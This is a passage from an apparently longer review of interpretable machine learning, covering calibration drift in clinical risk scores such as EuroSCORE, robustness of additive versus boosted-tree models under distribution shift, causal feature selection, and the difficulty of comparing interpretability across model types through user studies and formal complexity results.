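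These findings complicate Rudin's argument that large Rashomon sets make accurate simple models likely. The more near-best models there are, the less reason we have to trust conclusions about the world drawn from any one of them. *VAR* (2025) makes a similar point about the usual practice of judging feature importance from a single model. Some researchers, including Rudin, therefore study how much a conclusion varies across the set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right margin for such a set depends on the application.

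Near-best models often have much in common. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) drew 100 sets of curves from the near-best additive models for each of two medical datasets. Many of the curves followed similar patterns, while others varied. Seeing a curve rise in all 100 models is better evidence than seeing it rise in one. But all 100 use the same records and additive form, so they could share a mistake like the one about asthma.

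Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, propose another remedy. Before training, they fix the list of concepts and how contributions add up, so that explanations from different runs have the same format. This makes the runs easier to compare, but their explanations can still differ. Models 2*a* and 2*b* also share a format, since both are weighted sums of the same two doses.

Defenders reply that experts can choose between equally good models if they can read them. In the statistics blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse your uninterpretable model*, Jessica quotes her colleague Keith, who argues that experts may easily see which models are less likely to work on new data. She agrees that analysts should involve experts early. For instance, a pharmacologist who knows that drug B has no effect on blood pressure could reject two of the three models. This is an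 advantage over opaque models, but the information that decides between the models comes from the pharmacologist, not the records. If nobody knows how the drugs work, someone has to observe patients who take one drug without the other.

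## How interpretable models perform when the context changes

Suppose hospital A uses a short points score to sort its patients into a high-risk group, of whom 10% die, and a low-risk group, of whom 2% die. The hospital prints these figures on the score card as predicted risks. Hospital B adopts the card. Its patients are similar, but better treatment halves the death rates to 5% and 1%.

At hospital B, the card still separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but every risk printed on it is double the true risk. A description of how the card works is equally accurate at both hospitals, so reading the card doesn't help anyone at B notice the error. An opaque model fitted to hospital A's records would go wrong in the same way.

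A readable form does not by itself protect a model when the context changes. It could make failures rarer, because a simple model may learn fewer accidental patterns. It could also make them more common, because a restricted form may fit only the training cases. Comparisons on real data have given mixed results.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank cases correctly. It is usually measured by the ROC-AUC, which medical researchers also call the c-statistic. If each group contains half of the patients and ties count as half, the card's ROC-AUC is 0.68 at hospital A and 0.67 at hospital B, so its discrimination barely changes.

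A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. A simple check is to divide the observed number of deaths by the predicted number. This ratio is 1 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B.

Whether poor calibration matters depends on the decision. A hospital that fills a fixed number of monitoring beds with its highest-risk patients only needs to rank patients correctly. But if hospital B uses the card to monitor everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 6%, it will monitor the whole high-risk group, although their real risk is 5%.

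Predictions can also be right on average but too extreme. Statisticians check for this by fitting

log-odds(observed risk) = a + b × log-odds(predicted risk)

to new patients, where b is the calibration slope. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to a real risk of 25%. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too modest, as *Perioperative risk scores* explains.

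A model's ROC-AUC can fall even when its predictions are as good as before, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. If only 10% of hospital A's patients belonged to the high-risk group, the card's ROC-AUC would be 0.63 instead of 0.68, although both printed risks would still be right. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease. The models' median c-statistic was 0.76 on the original data and 0.64 on new data, and about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

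Hospital B could repair the card by printing 5% and 1% on it. A logistic regression is almost as easy to repair. Halving a small risk subtracts about 0.7 from its log-odds, so the hospital only has to change the model's constant. But readability is no advantage for this kind of repair, because the hospital could also subtract 0.7 from an opaque model's log-odds without understanding anything else about that model.

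Both repairs require outcomes from hospital B. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 3% of hospital B's patients die, a test there would need data from roughly 3,300 to 6,700 patients.

### EuroSCORE and heart surgery

EuroSCORE, a points score that predicts deaths after heart surgery, went wrong in much the same way as the invented card. According to EuroSCORE's own history, its developers collected data on 97 risk factors for each patient and published a simple additive score in 1999. A few years later, when most hospitals had computers, they published a logistic version, which adds up weights and converts the total into a probability. A surgeon can read both versions, but needs a computer or calculator to calculate the second.

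Van Calster and colleagues report how EuroSCORE performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk of death rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Overprediction therefore grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7, but the c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

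Patients were older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their predicted risk. The researchers suggest that surgeons had become more willing to operate because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. These figures are for the logistic version, which *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) describes as no longer suitable for modern heart surgery.

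Single hospitals have also tested the additive points score and EuroSCORE II, a newer model that the developers fitted to more recent patients.

| Patients | Observed deaths | Additive score | Logistic version | EuroSCORE II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospital, 2012 to 2014 | 2.4% | 5.0% (median) | 10.7% (median) | 1.6% (median) |
| Another single centre | 3.65% | 5.14% | 6.60% | 3.51% |
| Latin American centre, 2019 to 2026 | 7.9% | about 5.2% | not reported | 3.1% |

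The Dutch figures come from *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*. They compare a median prediction with an average death rate, and a few patients at very high risk usually pull the average predicted risk above the median. The two older versions clearly predicted too many deaths, but it is less certain that EuroSCORE II predicted too few.

*Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II* reports that the new model was almost exactly right on average at the second centre, but overpredicted mortality for low-risk patients (1.29% predicted, 0.7% observed).

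In both hospitals, the hand-calculated additive score came closer to the observed death rate than the logistic version, perhaps partly by luck. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, the developers introduced the logistic version because the additive score underestimated the risk of high-risk patients. As surgery became safer, that underestimate would have offset some of the general overprediction.

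At the Latin American centre, which lies 2,600 metres above sea level, EuroSCORE II instead underestimated deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that 2.5 times as many patients died there as the model predicted. The old additive score was closer, with 1.5 times as many deaths as predicted, and in 2019 it was nearly right. Updating to EuroSCORE II improved calibration in Europe but would have worsened it at this centre.

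Testing a model in many places can still leave wide uncertainty about how it will perform in a new one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting Covid-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The results implied a 95% probability that the number of deaths in a new group would be between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a prediction model is never truly validated, and that hospitals should test a model locally before introducing it.

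Readability does help with repairs that go beyond correcting the average. EuroSCORE has a separate weight for each risk factor, so researchers can check which weights have changed. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found that the weight for an urgent operation had been relatively stable, whereas surgery on the thoracic aorta had come to add less risk than its weight in the fixed model implied. Someone who read that old weight correctly would still have overestimated the risk. The researchers needed data from new operations to discover this, but because each risk factor had its own weight, they could see which one to correct.

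### Regressions and opaque models on the same records

None of these tests included an opaque model, so they can't show whether one would have deteriorated less than EuroSCORE. Davis and colleagues made such a comparison in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They fitted seven models to 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, then tested the models on each of the following nine years.

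All seven models kept their discrimination, with c-statistics around 0.75. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models predicted too many cases. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would eventually have overpredicted by 24%, so the two opaque models must have lowered their average prediction in response to changes in the patients' features. One possible reason is that they can give a feature different effects in different patients. A regression gives each feature a single weight, which may be right only for the old mix of patients, as in the example of the drug and the gene variant.

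How an analyst fits a readable model also affects how much it drifts. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also compared models that predicted death within 30 days of admission. Regressions again tended to drift more than the random forest and the neural network, but a logistic regression with a penalty on the squares of its weights drifted about as little as the random forest. The penalty shrinks the weights but doesn't change the model's form, so this regression is as readable as one without it.

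*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical prediction models, cites a study of hospital readmissions that found the opposite ranking. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their predictions were somewhat too extreme. In a second study, boosted trees and a neural network had slopes close to 1, but a random forest had a slope of 1.41. In a third, on deaths among dialysis patients, the slope for logistic regression was as high as 1.57. The studies differ in their patients, sample sizes and outcomes, and neither regressions nor opaque models perform consistently better.

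An opaque model can fail in the same way as EuroSCORE. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports on a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At a new hospital, its ROC-AUC was almost 0.90, but the number of cases was only 61% of what it predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.30, so if the forest predicts ten times the odds for one patient as for another, the real odds differ by a factor of only about two.

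*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that calibration worsened earlier and further than discrimination. A hospital that monitors only the ROC-AUC, which measures discrimination, would miss the worsening calibration. The decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as more missing inputs and late data, than with changes in the patients.

### Changes in what the features measure

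A readable model names its features, but two hospitals may record different things under the same name. Suppose hospital A records diabetes only when it is already in a patient's file, while hospital B tests everyone. Many of the cases recorded at hospital B are then mild, yet the model gives them the same points as the more serious cases at hospital A. Its predictions are therefore worse at hospital B even though that hospital measures diabetes better, an effect that Van Calster and colleagues warn about.

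Some features also depend on judgement. The Wells score estimates how likely it is that a patient has a blood clot in the lungs, and for one of its items the doctor must judge whether any other diagnosis is less likely. Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors' agreement on this item was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two studies of the whole Wells score found agreement of 0.38 and 0.47. Two doctors who fully understand the score can therefore calculate different results for the same patient.

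Opaque image models have a different weakness, because they can use differences in measurement that nobody has listed as features. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight and similar characteristics, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital processes, such as scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

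The network had apparently learned how the hospital examines patients with suspected fractures, and another hospital may use its scanners differently. If a points score gave points for the type of scanner, a doctor would see this and could object. But a reader may not recognise that a feature with a medical name reflects hospital practice, as with asthma in the pneumonia models.

Hospitals often have to wait for outcomes, so some researchers look only for changes in the features. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) monitor how much each feature contributes to the predictions. For example, a model might add two features, the first ranging from 0 to 1 in the training data and the second from 1 to 2. If the two ranges swap in new data, the predictions keep the same distribution but the contributions change.

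With an additive model, an analyst can read these contributions directly off the curves. Mougan and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features and also work for opaque models. But no monitor of this kind could have warned hospital B, because its patients have the same features as hospital A's. Every contribution is therefore the same, and only the number of deaths differs.

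### Regions with no training data

Few comparisons of readable and opaque models on tabular data test them under distribution shift. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark, contains 15 classification tasks with real shifts, but Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that it mainly compares neural networks and general methods for making models robust. On shifted data, Billa and colleagues tested only readable models.

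Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore tested CoGA2M, their additive model with terms for pairs of features, and LightGBM, the program for boosted trees, under a severe form of covariate shift. They removed a region from the interior of each dataset, trained both models on the remaining cases and tested them on the removed ones.

An additive model could have an advantage when new cases combine features in ways that are missing from the training data. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two features between 0 and 1, and the training data contain no cases in which both features lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The data can still include cases in which the first feature is 0.5 and the second is 0.1 or 0.9. An additive model can therefore learn each feature's effect across its full range and predict correctly inside the gap. A method that relies on similar cases has none close to the middle of the gap. The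 additive model loses this advantage if the features interact in the gap in a way that its terms cannot express.

Dimitriadis and colleagues used two competing algorithms to find difficult regions. One learned from the cases outside a region and predicted those inside it. The other, an evolutionary search, kept changing the region to make these predictions worse. The researchers saved each region that lowered R² further. They began with 48 regression datasets that had only numeric features and obtained usable regions for 40. For the final test, they used the hardest group of regions in each dataset.

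They then excluded datasets on which the comparison would have meant little because both models had an R² below 0 inside the regions, both stayed above 0.9 there, or neither reached 0.5 even on ordinary test cases. This left 22 of the 40.

CoGA2M's R² fell less than LightGBM's between ordinary test cases and the removed regions on 18 of the 22 datasets. For concrete strength, CoGA2M's R² fell from 0.93 to 0.75, while LightGBM's fell from 0.91 to 0.48. On average, CoGA2M's drop was 0.247 smaller, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488. CoGA2M also had the higher R² inside the removed regions on 16 of the 22 datasets.

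Two datasets, one on laptop prices (2.117) and one called "treasury" (1.249), contribute more than 60% of the total advantage. The median advantage is about 0.12. Both models had a negative R² in the regions of the laptop data, so the researchers should have excluded this dataset by their own rule. The mean advantage is 0.16 without the laptop data and 0.10 without either dataset. However, CoGA2M still does better on 17 of the 21 datasets other than the laptop data. If each model were equally likely to do better on each dataset, the probability of CoGA2M doing better on at least 17 would be 0.4%.

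The excluded datasets are a bigger problem for the claim that additive models are more robust. On two of them, "cpu-act" and "cpu-small", CoGA2M had R² values of −111 and −232 in the removed regions, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM on both. An R² of −232 means the squared error was 233 times as large as if the model had always predicted the mean. Including these two datasets would turn the average advantage of 0.247 into a disadvantage of about 14.

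CoGA2M thus usually lost less accuracy than LightGBM, but its failures were sometimes far more severe. These severe failures probably occurred because its smooth curves can rise or fall steeply where there are no data, whereas the predictions of boosted trees tend to stay near the outcomes in the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such structure unsupported by data in some of CoGA2M's curves and heat maps. They plot the training cases on each one so that readers can see where data are lacking. Someone who relies on a model in a hospital might prefer the method with milder failures, even if it usually loses more accuracy.

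The search for regions may also have favoured CoGA2M. On 16 of the 22 datasets, the researchers used nearest neighbours to try to predict the missing cases. Boosted trees also rely on averages over groups of similar cases, so regions that are hard for nearest neighbours may be particularly hard for LightGBM. CoGA2M's mean advantage was 0.31 on those 16 datasets, compared with 0.07 on the six where the researchers used a different algorithm. Six datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, but Dimitriadis and colleagues accept that the choice of algorithm strongly affects which datasets break.

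The test included only one opaque model, LightGBM, and only one kind of shift, so it didn't cover changes like the better treatment at hospital B. The results suggest that additive structure can help a model predict cases between those it has seen. They don't show that a model small enough to read has the same advantage, because CoGA2M uses every pair of features.

### Models that use only causes

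Some researchers propose avoiding these failures by choosing features that cause the outcome. A cause should work the same way everywhere, whereas a symptom may be a good predictor in one hospital and a poor one in another where doctors treat it early. The proposal suits interpretable models because a short list of causes is easy to understand and defend.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate the idea with a small artificial example. In medical terms, a patient's dose of a poison could be the cause, the severity of the illness the outcome, and a symptom score its effect:

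dose = noise with variance E²

severity = dose + noise with variance E²

symptom score = severity + noise with variance 1

The number E differs from place to place. If a model uses only the dose, the best weight for the dose is 1 everywhere. If it uses both features, the best weights are 1/(1 + E²) for the dose and E²/(1 + E²) for the symptom score. Both weights are 0.5 when E is 1, but they are 0.2 and 0.8 when E is 2. Only the model that uses the dose alone has an interpretation that holds in every place.

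But a stable weight does not guarantee a small error. The table shows the mean squared error of the dose-only model and of a model that uses both features with the weights that are best when E is 1.

| E in the new place | Dose only | Both features, weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 |

When E is 2, the model with both features has the wrong weights for its new context, but its error is still less than a third of the causal model's because the symptom score carries information that the dose doesn't. The causal model has the lower error when E is very small, or when the new hospital suppresses the symptom completely, so that the score is pure noise. In the second case, with E at 1, the causal model's error is 1 and the other model's is 1.5.

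In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the proposal on 16 real classification tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contains several domains, such as different groups of people, so Nastl and Hardt could train models on some domains and test them on others.

For every task, they used published research to sort the features. For diabetes, for instance, they classified education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal" because both affect the risk of diabetes, but people with diabetes also change their habits. They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and other methods on the causes alone, on the causes and arguably causal features together,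 and on all features.

On all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within statistical error. Models with the wider set of causal features also did at least as well as models with only the clear causes. On 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only the clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome, and a points score based on the same few features could hardly have done better.

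Using only causes did not even reduce the loss of accuracy between domains. Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than causal models on seven tasks. The causal models lost less only in predicting deaths in hospital, where they always predicted the more common outcome. Nastl and Hardt had identified effects of the outcome for five tasks, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new domains on all five. Methods that search for invariant relations did no better than ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features.

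The researchers may have misclassified some features, so they also tried removing or adding single features and drew 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets did better than the full set in new domains. The exceptions came from predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where models did better without the feature that records which skill the question tests, although this is one of the clearest causes in the study.

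These results are consistent with the theory that a causal model has the smallest worst-case error when the features can change by any amount. The theory holds only if the data include all direct causes and the relation between those causes and the outcome stays the same. Nastl and Hardt argue that real tabular data rarely meet these conditions. Hospital B doesn't meet the second one, because its treatment changes how the patients' risk factors affect their chance of dying, so a card built only from true causes would have overpredicted there just as much.

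They also suggest why using all features works well. If domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best prediction for a given combination is the same in every domain. An analyst whose predictions are close to the best in one domain will then do well in the others, and using more features helps. They say causal methods may still prove useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where the asthma pattern would do harm.

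*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the features Nastl and Hardt classified as causal did not keep the same relation to the outcome when the context changed. Some non-causal features did, and models that used all features benefited from them. On this view, Nastl and Hardt's results show that the assumptions of the causal approach failed on these datasets, not that stable causal features are useless.

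The objection supports the principle but makes it harder to apply. If a feature's causal role does not guarantee that its effect is stable, analysts have to check its stability with outcomes from several contexts. An analyst who has data only from hospital A cannot do this, however readable the model is. Yu and colleagues note that no existing method for coping with distribution shift brings large improvements across all kinds of shift, and they recommend finding out which shifts a given model can handle.

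## Why interpretations of different models cannot yet be compared

Suppose a hospital wants to flag high-risk patients and has two models that are equally accurate on its records. One is a decision tree with 12 leaves. The other is a points score with 9 terms, one for each yes-or-no feature. The hospital wants to use the more interpretable one.

Counting parts works within one family of models. A tree with 12 leaves is simpler than a tree with 30, and a score with 9 terms is simpler than a score with 15. But there is no exchange rate between leaves and terms. The optimisation problem of Rudin and colleagues doesn't supply one, because its penalty counts leaves for a tree and nonzero weights for a score. Other measurements favour different models:

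| Measurement | Tree with 12 leaves | Score with 9 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parts to remember | 11 tests and 12 predictions | 9 features, 9 weights and a threshold |
| Checks for one patient | 3 or 4 if the tree is balanced, up to 11 if it is one-sided | 9 |
| Arithmetic for one patient | none | a sum of up to 9 numbers |
| Effect of one feature | depends on the other features | always the same number of points |
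| Length in bits | 75 | 64 with whole-number weights, 130 with two decimal places |

A balanced tree is quicker to use on a single patient, while the score makes it easier to see how much diabetes matters. The last row shows how many binary digits it takes to write each model down, if there are 20 features to choose from and the weights lie between −10 and 10. This is an unreliable common unit because the ranking depends on how many decimal places the weights have, which makes little difference to a nurse with a calculator.

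Translating one model into the other's form doesn't give a neutral answer about which is simpler either. If each of the nine features is worth one point and the score flags patients with at least five, the equivalent tree has 252 leaves, so the 12-leaf tree looks far simpler. But some trees, such as the four-leaf tree for the product of two features, have no equivalent score over the same features, so translating trees into scores makes the score look simpler.

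Billa and colleagues state that nobody can compare interpretability consistently and objectively across such different kinds of model, so their benchmark of readable models compares predictive performance instead. They also assign each method to one of Lipton's three notions of transparency, placing decision trees under simulatability and linear models under decomposability. This classifies the models but doesn't rank them. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, adds that even simulatability is ambiguous, because it doesn't measure how much effort a prediction takes.

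*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes a single interpretability number for medical models, a weighted sum of four components. One uses the model's parameters, layers and attention heads, but a tree or a points score has no attention heads. Another rates post-hoc explanations, which are unnecessary for a model that people can read directly. A third depends partly on whether clinical experts would expect the features behind a prediction. This could reduce the score of the pneumonia model that showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, although exposing that pattern was the main benefit of being able to read the model.

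The choice of weights can also decide the ranking. Suppose the tree gets 0.9 and 0.5 on two components, and the points score gets 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the tree ranks higher, by 0.74 to 0.68. Swapping the weights puts the points score ahead, by 0.72 to 0.66.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. They complained that researchers largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguished three levels of evaluation.

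**Application-grounded evaluation** tests real users on the real task. The hospital could give the tree to some doctors and the score to others, then count the high-risk patients that each group misses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure how much human-written explanations help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but the result might not hold for nurses or for another disease. It also doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Doctors may do better with the score only because they have used similar ones before.

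**Human-grounded evaluation** gives people a simplified task, so researchers can often recruit laypeople. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output for a new case, or say what would change the prediction. The researcher has to decide which simplified task preserves what matters in the real one, and this choice may determine which model is judged more interpretable. Predicting the output probably favours the tree, which needs only three or four checks if it is balanced. Finding a change that would reverse the prediction may favour the score, because a reader only has to find enough points.

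**Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people and instead uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or the proxy. They leave open which proxies suit which applications. The user studies that Babbar and colleagues cite give some support to counting leaves, but those studies compared trees only with other trees.

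Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest connecting the three levels by building a large matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One entry might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Researchers could then look for properties that make tasks alike, such as how much time readers have, how expert they are, and whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that this would be expensive. With 20 tasks, 10 methods and 250 participants per entry, the matrix would need 50,000 participants.

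### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance

*Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposes three criteria for judging an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, including whether its errors fall mainly on one group and whether it stays accurate when the data change slightly. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

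Murdoch and colleagues count a new method as an improvement if it does better on at least one criterion without "unduly harming" the others. They don't say how much harm is undue, so the rule can't rank two methods if each is clearly better on a different criterion.

The hospital's two models are equally accurate by assumption, and both have high descriptive accuracy because people read the interpretation directly off the model. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) proposes a way to measure descriptive accuracy, based on ISO 5725, an international standard for measurements. It divides descriptive accuracy into trueness, meaning that interpretations are right on average, and precision, meaning that repeated interpretations agree. This could help in choosing between post-hoc methods, but it can't distinguish the hospital's two models, because a correct reading of a tree and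 a correct reading of a score are both perfectly true and precise.

Descriptive accuracy is hard to measure for opaque models too. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often just show a few hand-picked interpretations that look reasonable. They recommend simulated data as a partial solution. A researcher could generate outcomes from the product of two features, train a network until it predicts almost perfectly, and check whether the interpretation method finds the interaction. This test works only if the network has learned the relation built into the data.

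The choice between the tree and the score therefore depends on relevance, the least precise criterion. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) describe audiences in more detail by distinguishing formal, practical and personal knowledge, each of which can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. A patient may have no formal medical knowledge but years of personal experience with a disease. Suresh and colleagues also separate people's long-term goals from their immediate tasks with a model. These distinctions help researchers recruit the right participants, but they don't measure how much insight those participants gain.

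A lawsuit over admissions to Harvard University shows why two readable models can leave a dispute open. Murdoch and colleagues describe a logistic regression by Harvard's own researchers in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a weight of −0.418, which lowers the odds of admission by about a third, other things being equal. The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis and argued that Harvard was using race unfairly, partly through subjective "personal ratings". Harvard's expert found no significant effect after accounting for certain other variables.

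Both sides could read the regressions, so higher descriptive accuracy would not have resolved the dispute, and better predictions would not necessarily have done so either. If admissions officers give some applicants biased ratings and then rely on them, including the ratings makes a model more accurate but hides part of the discrimination. If the ratings are fair, leaving them out can make admissions look discriminatory when they are not. Choosing the right model requires knowing how the officers arrived at the ratings. Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed because regressions like these can at best show an association, not a cause. Their three criteria do not explain how to decide which variables belong in the model.

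### Experiments with people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that researchers can't measure interpretability directly, but can change a property of a model, such as its number of features, and measure how this affects what people do. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants and published their hypotheses in advance.

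Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression that explained 82% of the variation in prices. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Only some participants in each group could see the model's weights. All participants saw the same apartments with all eight features. The two models made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any differences in behaviour on those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

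The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five roughly equal groups, one of which had no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, and those who could see the eight-feature model's weights were the worst.

But when the apartments were ordinary, people with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The study had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller difference may have gone unnoticed. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it.

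The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The regression adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than those who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without any model made the best estimates, and people who could see the model's weights did worse than those who could not.

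A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people less likely to correct the model if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had distracted people from the unusual apartment.

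These experiments show that two measures of interpretability can disagree even for a single regression. Showing two weights made the model easiest to predict but also made people worse at noticing its mistakes. The experiments covered only linear models, one task and laypeople, so they don't establish whether a tree is more interpretable than a points score or how doctors would behave.

They also don't show that readability is useless for finding errors. The researchers designed the unusual apartments by reading the weights and noticing that the model valued bathrooms too highly. The researchers who found the asthma problem were examining a model before anyone used it on patients. A person inspecting a model in advance may benefit from details that distract someone judging a single case.

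More recent experiments qualify these results but do not settle the matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted the demand for rental bikes, and some could see plots of how a model used each feature. Those who saw the plots made smaller errors on average, possibly because they learned how the features related to demand, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). Even if the plots did reduce the average error, people who saw them could still do worse on rare, unusual cases.

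Other studies measure people's opinions. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), about thirty participants rated three ways of presenting a rule-based model's output for four patient profiles. They rated simplified presentations significantly more interpretable and more useful, and AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from other participants' ratings. But opinions may not predict behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, participants expressed slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they did not follow its predictions more closely.

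In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 practising clinicians from six countries, most with at least six years of experience, compared two points-based scores for each of four tasks, such as predicting sepsis. Without knowing which method had produced each score, they judged which was closer to the reasoning in clinical guidelines and which would be easier to use at the bedside under time pressure.

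Researchers could use the same design to compare a tree with a score, but clinicians' judgements of ease don't measure how quickly or correctly they use a model. Measuring speed or accuracy takes many more people. Suppose doctors apply the tree correctly 90% of the time and the score 85% of the time. If each doctor makes one prediction, a study needs nearly 700 doctors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could need fewer if each doctor made many predictions.

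### Questions that are hard to answer even for a decision tree

In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) asked which questions about a model a computer can answer efficiently. They developed FOIL, a logical language for asking questions about models with yes-or-no features. For example, a lender could ask whether a model ever accepts a married applicant without children, or whether certain entries on an application guarantee acceptance regardless of the other entries. The answers are exact, so they are faithful to the model.

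Decision trees make many of these questions easy to answer. To find out whether a tree ever accepts a married applicant without children, a computer follows every path consistent with those two entries and checks whether any ends in acceptance.

But Arenas and colleagues proved that, for decision trees, it is NP-hard to determine whether a partly completed application can be filled in so that the tree accepts it and would still accept it if any single entry were different. A lender might ask this to find out whether an application can be safe from a single clerical error. Following one application through the tree is easy, but this question also involves every application that differs from it in one entry. Those applications can end in different parts of the tree, and each choice of an entry can affect many of them.

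They also found questions that are easy for points scores but NP-hard for trees. One is whether an applicant who controls some entries on a form, but not the results of the lender's credit checks, can choose entries that guarantee acceptance whatever the checks show.

To guarantee acceptance under a points score, an applicant chooses the highest-scoring answer for each entry they control and assumes the worst for the rest. An applicant who can collect 7 points and lose at most 2 in the credit checks is certain to be accepted if the threshold is 5. With a decision tree, the best choice for one entry can depend on all the others, because each entry affects which tests come next.

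Trees are better for other questions, such as what share of all possible applications a model accepts. A leaf reached after three different yes-or-no tests covers one eighth of the possible applications, so an analyst only has to add up the shares of the accepting leaves. For a points score, the analyst has to count the possible applications that reach the threshold. This is easy when the points are small whole numbers, but no known fast method gives an exact count for arbitrary weights.

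NP-hardness is no obstacle for the hospital's 12-leaf tree. The tree tests at most 11 features, so a computer can try all 2,048 combinations. Arenas and colleagues also built a program for a set of easier questions, and it took at most 2.5 seconds per question on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features. Small trees can therefore still be readable, but the proofs show that a claim that trees are interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies which questions people want to answer.

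### Whether a general measure is possible

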